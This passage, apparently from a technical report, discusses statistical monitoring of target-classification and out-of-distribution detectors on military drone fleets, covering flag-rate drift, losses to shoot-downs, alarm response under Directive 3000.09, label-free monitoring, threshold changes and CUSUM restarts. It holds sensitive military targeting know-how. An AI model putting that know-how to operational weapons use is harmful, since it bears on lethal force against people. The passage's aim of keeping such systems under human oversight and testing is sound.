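The flag rate can also stay normal while the model gets worse, as it would if an armed group took over the white pickup trucks in the earlier example. Confirmed outcomes could reveal the change, but *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) notes that the correct labels needed to measure a loss of accuracy are often late, costly or missing. This is likely to be at least as true in enemy territory.

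Pooling also can't correct a detector that flags new vehicles less often than known ones. In the hardest of Lee and Kim's radar tests described earlier, the detector flagged 14% of known vehicles but 9% of withheld ones. If new vehicles like these replaced a fifth of the traffic, the flag rate would fall from 14% to 13%. Analysts should therefore investigate unexplained falls in the flag rate as well as rises.

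Lost aircraft bias the rate too. Suppose four of the forty aircraft fly over an area with unfamiliar decoys and flag 3% of their tracks, while the rest flag 1%. The true fleet rate is 1.2%, but if the enemy shoots down all four before they report, the recorded rate is 1%. One-way munitions have the same problem on every successful attack because impact destroys any stored data, so they need to transmit their scores before the final dive. For other aircraft, analysts should keep a separate count of missing reports and compare the areas where aircraft disappeared with the areas from which they returned safely.

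### Responding to a fleet alarm

Directive 3000.09 requires the services to watch for changes in the operating environment that call for more testing, and a fleet alarm could start that process. The programme office should decide in advance who investigates an alarm and what restrictions apply during the investigation. If flags rise only in snow, for example, the commander could require an operator to approve every target in snow while leaving other missions unchanged. Restricting the whole fleet would be safer if the cause were unknown, but it would also give an enemy a reason to provoke flags with decoys.

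After checking for a dirty lens or a changed threshold, investigators need to find out whether the classifier has become less accurate. They could choose 100 recent tracks at random and identify the vehicles by other means. If the classifier's error rate has risen from its usual 5% to 15%, they can expect 15 errors instead of 5, a difference of 4.6 standard deviations. Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the images that a second model rates as most typical of the new data. This can reveal a harmful shift with fewer labels, but the random sample gives a fairer estimate of overall accuracy.

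*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) describes a way to monitor a model when labels are unavailable. The method measures how much plausible versions of the model's last layer disagree about a batch of inputs, and is meant to ignore shifts that don't reduce accuracy. Its guarantees depend on assumptions about the shift and the correct labels, so its results can help investigators decide where to look first but aren't enough to clear a weapon for use.

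The right change to the threshold depends on what caused the extra flags. If familiar vehicles score higher against a new background, developers can recalibrate the detector on local images of those vehicles. Raising the threshold to bring the flag rate back to 1% would be a mistake if the extra flags came from a new type of vehicle, because the detector would then miss more vehicles of that type.

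A fleet's flag rate can also improve the estimate of π, the share of OOD inputs used to set the threshold for each mission:

π = (flag rate − false alarm rate) / (1 − miss rate − false alarm rate)

With a flag rate of 1.2%, a false alarm rate of 1% and a miss rate of 30%, the share of inputs that are OOD (π) is about 0.3%. If π was lower before, the detector should now be made more sensitive. But this estimate depends heavily on the false alarm rate. If that rate had risen to 1.2%, the same flag rate would imply no OOD inputs.

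Any retrained model needs the full set of tests described in the previous section, even if the fleet's flag rate has returned to normal. Hao and colleagues retrained their classifier separately for each kind of altered image, without using labels. The flag rate on altered images fell to about the same level as on clean ones. Average accuracy across all the conditions rose from 39% to 62%, which still left more than a third of the answers wrong.

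A new release also changes the normal flag rate, so analysts have to measure it again on familiar tracks and restart the CUSUM. They can start the new total at half the limit instead of zero, in case the release has introduced a fault. In SigmaXL's example, this cut the time to detect a shift of one standard deviation from about 10 points to 6. False alarms became slightly more frequent, at one every 430 points instead of 465.
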